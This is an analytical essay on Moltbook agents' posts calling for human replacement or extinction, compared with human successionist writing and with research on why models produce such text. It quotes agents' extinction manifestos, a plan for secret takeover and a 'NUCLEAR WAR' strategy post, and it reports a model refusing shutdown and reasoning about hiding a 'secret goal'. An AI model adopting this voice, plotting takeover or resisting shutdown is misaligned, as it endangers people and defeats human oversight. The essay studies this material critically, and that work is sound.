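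Extinction is also permanent. Kulveit writes that nobody fully understands consciousness, meaning or value, so replacing humanity could destroy things whose importance people had not yet recognised. Bentham's Bulldog replies to a similar objection to handing over decisions that humans have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. If a handoff happened early, he would want a legal process for people to take back control. But he also says a full handoff would give AIs control of the legal system, so the process would work only if they chose to follow it. People who keep power can still give it to AIs later, but after giving it to much more capable AIs, they could get it back only with the AIs' consent.

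## Agent posts and human arguments compared claim by claim

Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* sorts the ideas that could make up a successionist ideology. Its scheme is useful for comparing the agents' posts with human writing because Kulveit published it in October 2025, three months before Moltbook opened, and so could not have designed it around the posts. He is not neutral, though, and calls successionist ideologies "false and dangerous".

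### Kulveit's four groups of ideas

Kulveit groups the ideas by how they make the end of human dominance easier to accept. Some devalue humanity by dwelling on cruelty, irrationality or damage to the environment, so that losing humanity seems less sad, or even fair. His example is Faggella's tweet that "dumb apes forever" would be a bad ending for life on Earth. Other ideas raise the standing of AI by claiming that AIs are humanity's children, that they are or will be conscious, or that favouring humans over them is a kind of bigotry. Others present succession as the inevitable course of history. The last group celebrates power and the victory of the strong over the weak. Here Kulveit quotes Andreessen's manifesto, which adapts a passage by Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who wrote the *Manifesto of Futurism* and co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto.

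Kulveit calls these ideas raw materials. A person can use one of them without being a successionist, as Andreessen does.

### Why Kulveit thinks they spread

Kulveit explains such ideas as a way to relieve cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Most people who build AI know the argument that it could end in catastrophe, and nearly all want to think of themselves as good. People who are only waiting for more powerful AI may grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, or want to be on the winning side. Believing that AI successors would be wonderful removes all of this discomfort, because it lets builders see themselves as heroes and the outcome as a happy one. Kulveit thinks successionism is a less common way to relieve the dissonance than milder beliefs, such as the idea that it is better for the good guys to build powerful AI first. He expects the pressure to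 relieve it to be strongest close to the AI companies and to grow as AI approaches human level.

One commenter objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar essay about AI safety. People who warn of a disaster can also see themselves as heroes. Kulveit replied that he had overlapping concerns about how ideas about doom spread and had made notes on them, and he accepted that he should have used several examples. His appendix answers some successionist arguments directly but briefly.

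The commenter is right that a comforting belief can still be true, and Kulveit himself says he is explaining why the ideas spread, whether or not they are true. His explanation fits some successionists better than others. Shiller concludes that humans should arrange their own extinction, which is not obviously comforting to anyone. Moravec published his forecast in 1988, when AI that could rival people was decades away. Faggella's symposium attracted employees of AI companies, as Kulveit would expect, but a guest list cannot show whether successionism is more common among them than among other people.

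### The claims side by side

Docs.rs' *aidaemon 0.2.1*, the published files of a program for running agents, includes a copy of Moltbook's 100 top posts from about 4 February 2026, with the full texts of the best-known ones. In that copy, the third article of the manifesto by the agent "evil" gives the agents' mission as "Total human extinction", so "evil" was threatening the death of people and not just the end of their influence.

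In "The Inevitability Principle", an agent called Shellraiser calmly argued that AI should take over from human governments. It was also promoting a cryptocurrency named after itself. Pollack's *With Friends Like These…* reproduces a post in which the agent Ollie-OpenClaw boasts of knowing how to end civilisation and imagines machines thriving on a planet without people.

This comparison of the posts with the human arguments is based on a qualitative reading of about a dozen texts. Votes decided which posts reached the top 100, and scripts could inflate votes, so a claim missing from these posts may have appeared elsewhere on the forum.

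| Claim | Human writers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Humans have grave failings | Shiller: ageing, cruelty, prejudice. Faggella: "dumb apes" | "evil": killing, pollution. Cybercassi: inefficiency, illogic |
| People enslave AIs | Rarely a reason for succession. Bentham's Bulldog favours rights for digital minds | "evil", EnronEnjoyer and others, often as the main complaint |
| AI is or will be more intelligent | Moravec, Sutton, Bentham's Bulldog: it will be | EnronEnjoyer, Shellraiser: it already is |
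| AI experience would be valuable | Shiller, Faggella | No agent. Shellraiser praises freedom from emotion |
| AIs are humanity's offspring | Moravec, Sutton | No agent. Shellraiser calls AI a creation that has surpassed its creator |
| Intelligence ought to spread through the universe | Effective accelerationists, Faggella | Ollie-OpenClaw predicts space colonies, but not as a duty |
| Succession is inevitable | Moravec, Sutton | "evil", Cybercassi, Shellraiser |
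| How it should or will happen | Shiller: fewer births, no force. Sutton: voluntarily | "evil": extermination. Cybercassi: a secret takeover. Shellraiser: willingly or not |
| What becomes of living humans | Shiller: comfort for the last generations. Moravec: pensions. Bentham's Bulldog: they keep the solar system | "evil": death. Cybercassi: subjection. Shellraiser: unclear |

The agents complain most often that people control or enslave them, a complaint that human successionists seldom make. EnronEnjoyer called collaboration with humans a euphemism for control and asked why agents that outthink people should keep to a script. Jorday, writing in Chinese, said that agents exist to serve people but need not be their slaves. Slavery wrongs the slave because the slave has interests of their own, so this complaint needs some reason to believe that agents have interests, which these agents don't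 give. WinWard's post "Awakening Code" asserts that agents are "thinking beings" without arguing for it. Moravec would have rejected the complaint even for machines far more capable than these agents, because he thought engineers could build them to enjoy their work.

Shiller and Faggella base their case for AI successors on how good the lives of AIs might be. But the agents who wrote most fiercely about replacing people ignored that argument or undercut it. The agent "evil" looked forward to a world of "Only logic", and Ollie-OpenClaw was proud that machines don't feel hunger, tiredness or fear. In "The Silicon Zoo", "evil" dismissed questions about consciousness as a distraction.

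On intelligence, the human writers mostly make predictions, whereas the agents claim they are already superior. As evidence, Shellraiser cites people's use of algorithms to recommend films, purchases and romantic partners, and argues that refusing algorithms a role in government is therefore inconsistent. But people can ignore those recommendations, unlike laws. Bentham's Bulldog also wants AIs to govern, but only after they have succeeded in smaller roles.

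The agents mainly use the idea of AIs as offspring as an objection. The agent that reminded another, named "evil", that humans had created them meant that agents owed people something. Moravec and Sutton use the same fact to suggest that people should let AIs inherit the world. The arguments about space also differ. Effective accelerationists think intelligence ought to spread through the universe, while Ollie-OpenClaw lists expansion into space among the benefits "for us", meaning machines.

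Cybercassi's "NUCLEAR WAR" has the most developed reasoning of these posts, and its first half argues against human extinction. Besides the power grid and the chip factories, Cybercassi gives two reasons why agents need people. Models trained only on each other's output would deteriorate, and agents, which work on what someone requests, would be "expensive calculators in an empty room" with nobody left to request anything. Erler made a similar point about game-playing programs that kept advancing science with nobody there to notice. But his concern was that nobody would be conscious, while Cybercassi's is that nobody would give agents work, and conscious AIs could presumably set tasks for themselves. Cybercassi also tells other agents not to support accelerationism, because the singularity (the point at which AI's progress escapes human control) "requires a stable platform to launch from".

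The second half of the post, which is numbered separately, reaches the opposite conclusion about what people are for. Cybercassi writes that agents are waiting until humans' "physical utility drops below the cost of their maintenance". Kulveit and his co-authors on gradual disempowerment fear something close to this, but the process they describe needs no plotters, and they want to prevent it. Cybercassi describes a conspiracy, takes the machines' side, and doesn't return to the question of who would then ask agents to do anything.

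### A passage from the manifesto

The first article of the manifesto by "evil" consists of six sentences about humans.

The claim that "humans are control freaks" is a complaint about how people treat machines. Sutton also objects to controlling AIs, but he concludes that people should guide them as parents guide children.

The agent "evil" writes, "Humans kill each other for nothing." Shiller also counts cruelty among the human failings that designers could leave out of artificial beings. He compares two possible populations, so his argument depends on the successors being less cruel. "evil" makes no such comparison, and in the next article it writes "We hunt" about the agents.

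The manifesto includes the line "Humans poison the air and the water," and Kulveit expects successionists to use environmental guilt in this way. The accusation would make sense from someone who cared about other living things, but the manifesto ends with a world of steel that has no place for forests or whales.

The agent "evil" writes, "Humans are a glitch in the universe." Effective accelerationists would disagree, because they think the universe tends to produce life and intelligence. Calling humans a glitch also assumes that someone meant the universe to work differently, and "evil" doesn't explain who.

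The claim that humans "do not deserve to exist" goes beyond anything in Shiller's case. He thinks other beings could have better lives, which is compatible with humans deserving every kindness while they are alive. The claim also applies to newborn children, who have not killed anyone or poisoned anything.

The agent "evil" writes of humans, "They are a biological error that must be corrected by fire." Shiller would let the population shrink over generations and rules out killing. The agent presents the end of humanity as a punishment, which needs no successor to justify it, so the passage would lose little if the agents planned to switch themselves off afterwards.

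Two of these sentences are about killing and pollution, which successionists also cite. But the passage lacks the defining successionist claim that the world would be better with AIs in it than with people.

### Robot stories and successionist essays

Journalists noticed early on that the manifesto resembled fiction. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook Mirror* compares it with Skynet, the computer system in the *Terminator* films that turns on humanity to ensure its own survival, and describes a theory that the agents were only role-playing. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, suggests that any version of Moltbook would probably have contained a manifesto about destroying all humans, because people like such stories so much.

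The closest match may be Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which factory-made workers called robots rebel and issue their own manifesto. They declare themselves stronger and more intelligent than people, call humans parasites, and order robots everywhere to kill them all. "evil" also makes each of these points across its two posts, and uses the word "parasites" in "The Silicon Zoo". Unlike "evil", which has no plans beyond a world of steel, Čapek's robots are made of artificial flesh and want to save the factories and go back to work.

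*R.U.R.* also anticipates the first half of "NUCLEAR WAR". After the massacre, the robots discover that they cannot make more robots because the only copy of the formula has burned, and they beg the last living man to rediscover it. Cybercassi warns agents about the same mistake. So the argument resembles fiction even though it looks like detached strategic analysis.

The images of steel and hunting come from *The Terminator* (1984), but the film's plot fits the manifesto less well. Skynet destroys people because it sees them as a threat, whereas "evil" calls them slow, weak cowards and describes killing them as "trash collection". Cybercassi raises an idea closer to Skynet's plan, that nuclear war might benefit machines, but only to reject it.

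Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) is about a computer that has killed everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. It hates humans for giving it a mind that it cannot freely use. The complaint about a "digital cage" in "The Silicon Zoo" is somewhat similar, but "evil" wants the audience gone, whereas Ellison's computer wants to keep its victims. Ollie-OpenClaw's post is closer to Ellison's story. It is a villain's monologue that presents the end of civilisation as a work of art, and although the agent claims to follow pure logic, its final instructions include causing as much suffering as possible.

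In another film, *The Matrix* (1999), a computer program in human form tells a prisoner that humans are a plague and that programs like him are the cure. The agent "evil" used very similar language, titling an article "The Human Plague" and calling agents "the cure" to human rot.

These likenesses are stronger than any between the manifesto and Shiller or Sutton. Successionist essayists address people and argue that people could accept the outcome. In the stories and the viral posts, machines speak as a group with a grievance, and killing or conquest follows. Judging by these few texts, the two posts by "evil" and the one by Ollie-OpenClaw belong with the fiction. "NUCLEAR WAR" also leans towards fiction, though it contains more argument than the others.

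The posts may also be modeled on real political writing. Propagandists called their victims vermin or disease long before anyone wrote about robots, and human manifestos often have numbered articles. Of Kulveit's four groups, the fourth, the celebration of power, best describes the manifesto's style. In the passage that Andreessen adapted from Marinetti, the hope is to force the unknown "to bow before man". The agent "evil" shows a similar taste for violence and machinery, but with man as the victim. Robot stories also borrow from political propaganda, so a shared phrase isn't enough to tell which of the two a post resembles more closely.

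To measure how closely agents' posts resemble essays and fiction, researchers could remove the names from passages of each and ask readers to sort them, or compare the wording by computer. Zhang and colleagues did neither. They counted keywords, which shows how rare anti-human posts were but not what those posts resemble.

### The quieter posts

"The Inevitability Principle" reads much more like an essay. Shellraiser describes a progression from tools to social systems to artificial intelligence, and concludes that the creation was always going to surpass its creator. Three steps chosen in hindsight don't establish a law, and Shellraiser offers no mechanism like Sutton's competition for resources and power. Its comparison with the dinosaurs, which "did not vote" on whether mammals should inherit the Earth, weakens its argument. An asteroid probably killed the dinosaurs, so their extinction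 is evidence that a dominant group can be unlucky, not that a better one was bound to replace it.

Shellraiser's post most resembles the human writing when it discusses choice. It says people can "evolve willingly, or be evolved upon", and that both paths lead to the same place. Barnett and colleagues offer a similar choice between hastening automation and waiting for others to start it. In both texts, readers can decide only the timing, not the outcome. Both also came from parties with something to sell. Shellraiser had launched its cryptocurrency about six hours before the post, which recommends the "Shellraiser ecosystem" as an upgrade.

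Shellraiser attributes people's resistance to "territorial instinct" and "cognitive dissonance". Kulveit also uses "cognitive dissonance", but to explain why people accept succession. The commenter who warned that either side could use such explanations was right, since Shellraiser uses them to dismiss objections without answering them.

If Kulveit is correct about why successionist ideas spread, Shellraiser's post should be more persuasive than the manifesto. The manifesto says humans are a plague and must burn, which gives an uneasy engineer no relief. Shellraiser writes that the weak resist evolution, the strong embrace it and the wise see it coming, so a reader who gives in can feel wise. Kulveit also mentions that some ideas spread because they set off social media's amplification mechanisms. That better explains the fame of the manifesto, which people shared in screenshots because it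 was alarming.

But Shellraiser's post also lacks the moral part of the human case. Shellraiser claims that AI would govern better than "chaotic democracies" but doesn't argue that AI would be happier or more virtuous. In Kulveit's terms, Shellraiser relies on inevitability and the right of the strong, and raises the standing of AI only by calling it superior.

In other mild posts, agents asked for freedom or partnership instead of succession. WinWard began "Awakening Code" with chains and suffocating constraints but ended by hoping that AI would be "a partner in shaping the destiny of humanity". MilkMan, writing in Dutch, also wanted agents and people to work together for a better future. Shipyard wrote of an internet that agents would build and govern for themselves, in a post that also advertised a token. None of the three called for humanity to disappear or stop governing itself. The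 liberation posts may not be independent, since several accounts used nearly the same titles and the same phrases about breaking free and forging a path.

Kulveit expected AIs to spread successionist ideas mostly in softer forms, such as partnership and "cosmic evolution", and seldom to call openly for replacement. He reasoned that AI personas that depend on winning people's help tend to claim consciousness and talk of partnership, while AI companies want their systems to seem harmless. The posts by WinWard and MilkMan fit his prediction, but the manifesto does not. However, Kulveit was thinking of chatbots that talk to people, whereas agents on Moltbook were writing mainly for other agents.

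Several agents criticised the manifestos and noticed their theatrical style. Mr_Skylight complained on 31 January that the forum rewarded "villain monologues" over useful work. TommyToolbot warned about posts on human extinction and suggested asking whether a post was meant to make readers think or act. An agent called m0ther answered the talk of power with the parable of the good Samaritan. These replies resemble ordinary complaints about bad behaviour on a forum. The critics did not discuss whether machines might deserve to succeed people, and "evil" had posted no argument on that question for them to answer.

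## The view that agents reproduce their training text

Some agents' posts resemble robot fiction, possibly because companies train language models on a great deal of it. On this view, an agent that promises to end the age of humans is continuing a text in a way that its training makes likely, as language models always do. The text in this case is a forum where machines talk among themselves, and human stories about that situation usually end badly for people.

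### Why a model would write like a robot rebel

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, give a detailed account of how this could happen in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They start from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict how documents continue. To predict the next comment in a forum thread, it has to represent the people in the thread, including what they want and how they write. A model therefore learns to imitate a huge range of real people and fictional characters, which they call personas. Developers then post-train the model on conversations between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting it so that the Assistant gives more helpful replies and fewer harmful ones. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly selects and refines one of the characters the model could already play.

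A model learns early on that the Assistant is an AI, and many AIs in fiction, such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator, are bad role models. Early in post-training, assistants sometimes say they want to take over the world to make as many paperclips as possible, a goal that comes from a well-known thought experiment about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues got a similar result from a finished model, Claude Opus 4. They asked it how it differed from other assistants and started its private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model added "making paperclips" and went on to reason about keeping this hidden. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal, so the likely source is human writing about AI.

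They also describe research on what happens inside a model when it becomes malicious. Training a model to write insecure code can make it express an unrelated wish to harm humans. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that grew stronger after such training. Strengthening the pattern made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Chen and colleagues found patterns for traits such as "evil" that a system prompt can also strengthen. An agent's malice may therefore come from the same internal patterns it uses to portray a fictional villain, and a line in SOUL.md could be enough to activate them.

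The characters that agents imitate can also be human. Anthropic says that AI assistants behave in human-like ways by default and that it would not know how to train one that did not. This helps to explain why the complaint that people enslave agents is common in the posts, though rare among human successionists. Marks and colleagues warn that if the Assistant believes people have forced it to do menial work, the model may portray it as resentful. Human writing contains many complaints from slaves, servants and office workers, and a model can apply their words to an agent that summarises documents all day, whether or not agents have interests that people could harm.

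Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their theory explains. On a rival view, the model has goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. Marks and colleagues see little sign of such goals in most text that models produce outside chats. But they admit that the patterns researchers can interpret inside a model may be mainly those left over from pre-training, which would make the evidence for their theory look stronger than it is.

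### How later training counteracts the stories

Less than 1% of Moltbook posts were hostile by Zhang and colleagues' keyword count. If models simply continued robot stories, there should have been more manifestos, and post-training is the obvious explanation for the low number. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a comparison to Reddit, using a language model to label hostility towards other participants. The two sites had similar shares of hostile posts, but people were much more hostile than agents in the comments, which suggests that the agents were not only reproducing Reddit.

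Post-training may affect agents less on a forum than in a chat, since developers do most of it on chats. Lu and colleagues, cited by Marks and colleagues, found a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to behaving like an assistant. Some conversations, including emotional ones, moved the models away from it. A forum where agents discuss their memory loss and servitude might have the same effect. In *Moltbook: After The First Weekend*, the blogger Scott Alexander wondered whether the phrase "you are a lobster" suspends a model's safety training. He considered that the agents might stop as soon as a plot became practical, or that the training might be failing in an unfamiliar setting.

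Tests by Marks and colleagues show that the effects of post-training can weaken outside chats without disappearing. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting. It continued the words as if they were part of a computer file and wrote no poem. But when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of instructions for making anthrax, also without chat formatting, it always changed the subject.

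Another test used a user's message that promised the model a task it liked if a coin came up heads and one it disliked if tails. The text stopped just before the result, and the model continued it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the model before post-training usually gave the two results about equal chances.

A Moltbook post probably falls between a chat and unformatted text. OpenClaw sends its prompts to the model as part of a session, so the Assistant still writes the reply, but it is addressing an audience of other machines. This makes it plausible that most posts would be polite and a few would sound villainous. The theory does not predict how many, and it would have fitted about as well if there had been a hundred times as many manifestos.

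### Agents that wrote as humans

Some of the best evidence that agents reproduce their training text comes from agents that wrote as if they were human. Alexander found several that discussed the replacement of humans this way. One called the prospect "scary" and suggested that "we" might adapt into something new. Another asked what would happen if AI did "our" productive labour. A third wrote that rereading *Accelerando*, Charles Stross's novel about runaway technological change, "as an AI is different", which implies that it first read the novel as something else.

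These posts make much more sense as human essays about automation, continued by a model that kept the human narrator, than as a machine's opinion about its own future. Claude also wrote as if it were human when Marks and colleagues asked it why humans crave sugar, referring to "our ancestors" and "our biology". Other agents invented experiences to suit the kind of post they were writing. One thanked a fellow agent for a new way of working and said it used to spend weeks debating the right architecture for software. Alexander points out that no AI could think about that for weeks, and that agents of this kind had existed for only a few weeks.

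The agent "evil" never confused which side it was on in this way, so showing that its posts reproduce training text requires other evidence. Speech borrowed from a villain is also harder to recognise, because the original speaker was often a machine too.

### Role-play and its effects

People who hold this view often say that the agents were only role-playing. Alexander had earlier described Moltbook on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, as somewhere between AIs imitating a social network and AIs having one. He proposed testing the difference by looking at what causes a post and what effects it has. If an agent complains about a tedious cryptocurrency project, for example, it matters whether the project exists, whether the agent complains more when the work goes badly, and whether it avoids such projects later.

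By this test, Alexander judged Moltbook "not too real yet". Agents founded religions and political movements but rarely continued them. An agent called ClaudeAlliance proposed a strike, and only two others offered to join. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) also discounts the agents' expressions of selfhood, attributing them to "narrative coherence" and the tasks they perform. The manifesto does badly on Alexander's test too, since nothing in the reports about the agent "evil" suggests that it tried to carry the manifesto out.

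But role-play can have real effects. Alexander relays a theory by the pseudonymous writer Janus that everything a language model does is a kind of pretending. A chatbot that pretends to be a helpful cook still gives the user a working recipe. Alexander also imagines a man at a Renaissance fair who plays a barbarian warlord so faithfully that he recruits a horde, robs the bank and overthrows the mayor. His crimes would be real even though he began by acting. Agents on OpenClaw can run programs and open files, so one that played a rebel thoroughly enough could do damage even if all its ideas came from old stories.

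### Tracing a reply to its sources

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto traced one reply of this kind to particular passages in a model's training data. In the conversation they examined, a person tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys "living and learning".

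An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if its training data included one more copy of a given passage. Doing this directly would mean training the model again for every passage, so the method works from the finished model. A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In simplified form, the estimate is

influence ≈ aᵀH⁻¹b

Here b is the direction in which training on the passage would push the parameters, and a is the direction that would make the reply more likely. H describes how much a change in each direction would worsen the model's fit to the rest of the training data. A passage scores highly if it pushes the parameters toward making the reply more likely, especially in directions that barely worsen that fit. Calculating H exactly is impractical for a large model, so Grosse and colleagues used an approximation. This let them study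 models with up to 52 billion parameters, whereas earlier work had stopped at 300 million.

For a small, 810-million-parameter model, the top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were otherwise almost unrelated to it. One was about Anglican bishops in America after the Revolution. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene with HAL from Arthur C. Clarke's *2010*, the sequel to *2001*. HAL says it enjoys working with humans and is sorry they cannot stay, and a crew member suspects it is lonely. The second passage was about a man near death in a desert. In the third, a chronically ill person's brain, stomach and other body parts argued about getting through the day.

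Only one of those three passages is about an AI. The other two are about people struggling to go on living, so the large model seems to have combined a machine character with a human theme. The passages shared few words with the reply, so the model was not copying them. The researchers also found that influence was usually spread over many passages, which suggests that models' behaviour does not typically come from memorising a handful of texts. If the manifesto arose the same way, its sources might include accounts of revolutions and revenge stories as well as *The Terminator*.

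The method has large gaps. Grosse and colleagues could search only part of the training data, so they probably missed passages with more influence than HAL's. A post-trained assistant wrote the reply, but they calculated the influences for a model that had only been pre-trained. Earlier research also found that influence functions for neural networks poorly predict the effects of actually retraining the model.

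### Changing what a model learns about AI

Retraining gives more direct evidence. In a small-scale test, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, changing only the text about AI in the training data. The first trained on ordinary web text. For the second, a filter removed most discussion of AI along with stories about evil machines, about 9% of the data. The third and fourth trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. AIs misbehaved in the third version's documents, while those in the fourth's faced similar temptations and behaved well. The documents included news reports, research papers, science fiction and film plots.

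The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one dilemma, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

| Training text | Dilemmas that the invented documents covered | Other dilemmas |
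|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs that misbehave | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs that behave well | 9% | 6% |

The second row supports the view that human writing about AI makes models behave worse. Removing that writing cut bad choices by 14 percentage points on one set of dilemmas and 18 on the other. But a model choosing at random would pick the bad action half the time, so 45% and 51% are close to chance. Ordinary writing about AI seems to have weakened a preference for good behaviour rather than created a strong preference for bad behaviour. The extra documents about bad AIs had a small effect on the dilemmas they covered and none on the others. The documents about good AIs had by far the largest effect.

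Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text, so pre-training still mattered. But the model trained on extra bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away. If so, the number of bad examples in a model's training data is a poor guide to how the finished assistant will act.

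Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of training before post-training preserved most of the benefit. A company could therefore counteract many old stories with a modest amount of new text. Marks and colleagues say that Anthropic has already trained models on stories about admirable AIs.

These models are far smaller than those behind Claude or GPT, and their post-training was simpler than what the leading companies use. Choosing between two actions is also very different from writing a manifesto. The filter removed stories, news and research about AI together, so the main comparison cannot show whether fiction in particular made the difference. Even so, the study is the best evidence that text about AI changes how models act when told they are AIs, because the researchers controlled what each model trained on.

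### Drift from assigned roles

If training text strongly influences agents, they might gradually abandon the characters their operators give them. Feng and colleagues looked for something like this on Moltbook by comparing each agent's public description of itself with what it wrote. They used a program that turns texts into lists of numbers and scores their similarity, with 1 as the maximum. Only 19% of posts and 18% of comments reached 0.6, the threshold the researchers chose for matching the author's description. Among agents active for at least five days, the average similarity fell from 0.526 on the first day to 0.484 over all five days.

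Upvotes seemed to speed up the drift. Feng and colleagues compared what 9,214 agents posted before and after their most upvoted post. For 71% of them, the later posts were less like the description, and the average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256.

In their survey of research on Moltbook, Brach and colleagues describe this as drift "toward broader training-data behavior". This is a stronger claim than *MoltNet* makes. Feng and colleagues call the agents' behaviour "knowledge-driven", but they mean only that a post scores below 0.6. They did not compare the later posts with training text or with what the same models write without an assigned character.

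The drift could have other causes. Many agents begin by introducing themselves, which makes their first posts unusually similar to their descriptions. The public description also differs from SOUL.md, which the researchers could not see. The score mostly measures subject matter, so an agent that calls itself a pirate and then discusses databases in a pirate's voice would score low while staying in character. *MoltNet* is therefore weak evidence that agents revert to their training, though it suggests that an agent's profile is a poor guide to what it will post.

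### Copied words, borrowed arguments and stock characters

The claim that agents reproduce their training text can mean that they copy its wording, reuse its arguments or play its stock characters. An agent can do any one of these without the others, and researchers would need a different test for each.

Copied wording is the easiest to look for. Researchers could search for distinctive phrases from the posts in public collections of training data, such as DCLM, the web text that Tice and colleagues used. They would also need to run the same search on posts by people for comparison, since everyone repeats common phrases. A long match would be good evidence of copying, but finding none would prove little because the makers of Claude, GPT and Gemini do not publish all their training data. Agents also copy one another, so researchers would have to start from the earliest post that used a phrase.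 In Feng and colleagues' data, 34.5% of posts had a title that appeared at least three times. Among the famous posts, those by "evil" are good candidates because they share the images of the plague and the cure with *The Matrix*, though this does not show that they copied a passage from it.

A search for matching wording would miss borrowed arguments. Cybercassi wrote that agents need people until robots can do the maintenance. In 1988, Moravec made machines' ability to maintain themselves a condition of the takeover he described. The reasoning is similar, but even a step-by-step match would not prove that one argument came from the other, because anyone who thinks about maintaining power stations might reach the same conclusion. A better test would be to train a model without any writing about machine takeovers and see whether it still produced the argument. That would be expensive, since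 each of Tice and colleagues' small models took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip.

It would be much easier to test whether agents are imitating stock characters. Researchers could run several companies' models through OpenClaw with the same plain SOUL.md and a neutral feed, and count how many villains' speeches each one wrote. If they all wrote some, the cause would probably be the human writing their training data shares. If only one did, its maker's post-training would be a more likely cause. The researchers could then change the setting by telling the same models that they were people on a human forum or AIs in an office. They could also use a model whose inner workings can be inspected, and check whether the pattern that Wang and colleagues linked to dubious characters was active while it wrote.

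The existing evidence supports this view best for stock characters. Claude's paperclips and the HAL passage both suggest that models take a role from human writing and express it in new words. There is less evidence about arguments, partly because few of the hostile posts contained an argument.

### Warnings and praise in the same training text

Researchers do not seem to have traced any post about human obsolescence to its sources. Grosse and colleagues' method requires access to the model and its training data, and for most Moltbook agents, only the companies that trained the models have both. Readers also usually cannot tell which model wrote a post.

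Even a complete trace might not show that the agent had absorbed a successionist view, because human writing contains warnings against succession as well as praise of it. A model could learn a robot's speech about exterminating people from a story whose author was horrified by the idea, or learn how an AI might deceive its makers from a paper on preventing such deception. Tice and colleagues mention both safety research and fiction among the writing that may teach models to misbehave. So Hendrycks and Kulveit, who both want to prevent a takeover, may have supplied as much material for obsolescence posts as Sutton did.

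The same training text can also produce the opposite kind of post, because it contains both manifestos and people mocking them. One agent, for example, told "evil" that its manifesto had "edgy teenage energy". Training explains why an agent could write either kind of post, but not why one agent wrote the manifesto and another mocked it, particularly if both ran on the same model. Explaining that requires knowing what else was in each agent's context window and how much was due to chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

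Posts from Moltbook may themselves become training text. To test the effect, Brach and colleagues trained an existing model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on about 232,000 of them. Its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 36.6% to 18.7% after the longest training. But the same amount of Reddit text lowered the score to 21.4%, and neither source consistently led to answers that were rated closer to human values. On this evidence, training a model on agents' posts is not much worse than training it on the human posts they imitate.

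## The view that agents echo their operators

People who say that agents echo their operators can mean three different things. An operator may have written a post or ordered it, as someone may have done with the manifesto by "evil". An operator may have given no such order but talked to an agent about the end of the human era for weeks, until the subject turned up in its posts. Or an operator may be a successionist. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, a man who wants attention can order a manifesto that he thinks is nonsense, and a woman whose worries about AI influence her agent's posts may be terrified of succession.

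### What posting times reveal

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li used the timing of posts to try to identify which agents had people prompting them. The heartbeat wakes an agent at set intervals, so an agent left to itself should post fairly regularly, whereas a person can prompt it at any time. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap.

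Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 4.0, 4.2, 3.9 and 4.1 hours. The average is 4.05 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.11 hours, so the coefficient is about 0.03. Another agent leaves gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 12 and 0.3 hours. Its average gap is 3.15 hours, but the standard deviation is about 5.1 hours, so its coefficient is about 1.6. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced, and those in between as mixed.

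In two weeks of data, 9,838 agents had posted at least five times, the minimum for a score. Li classed 15.3% of these agents as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. Li could not classify the 82% of all agents that had posted fewer than five times.

But a heartbeat only wakes an agent, which may then decide not to post. If an agent posts at random on a fraction p of its regular visits, its coefficient tends towards √(1 − p). An agent that posts on a quarter of its visits would score about 0.87, and it would have to post on more than three quarters of them to score below 0.5. So an agent that has run without human intervention since setup can easily fall in the mixed range.

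The measure can also miss an operator's influence. An operator could write "argue that humanity is finished" in SOUL.md and do nothing more, and the heartbeat would still send out the posts on schedule. Li accepts that operators can have agents post advertising this way. The coefficient is therefore much weaker evidence of who chose a post's content than of who triggered it.

Li also looked for the first author of each of six kinds of famous post, and concluded that none was a clearly autonomous agent. The first anti-human post in his data appeared on 30 January, and its author scored 0.881, which is in the mixed range. An agent posting at random on 22% of its visits would score about the same, so we can't tell from the score whether a person was involved.

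The post may not have been hostile, because Li's search terms included "humans are" and "obsolete", which would also match "humans are asleep" or a complaint about obsolete software. The slogan "No more humans" contains none of his terms. He found it separately, in posts from agents with very irregular timing, and a likely explanation for those posts is a person running a script.

### The shutdown

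Li's main evidence about anti-human posts comes from Moltbook's shutdown after the security breach. In the first version of his paper, dated 7 February, posts matching his search terms fell from 0.43% of all posts before the shutdown to 0.14% afterwards. In the 12 February version, which covers more days, they fell to 0.06%. He infers that this content depended on operators, who had to reconnect their agents before prompting them again.

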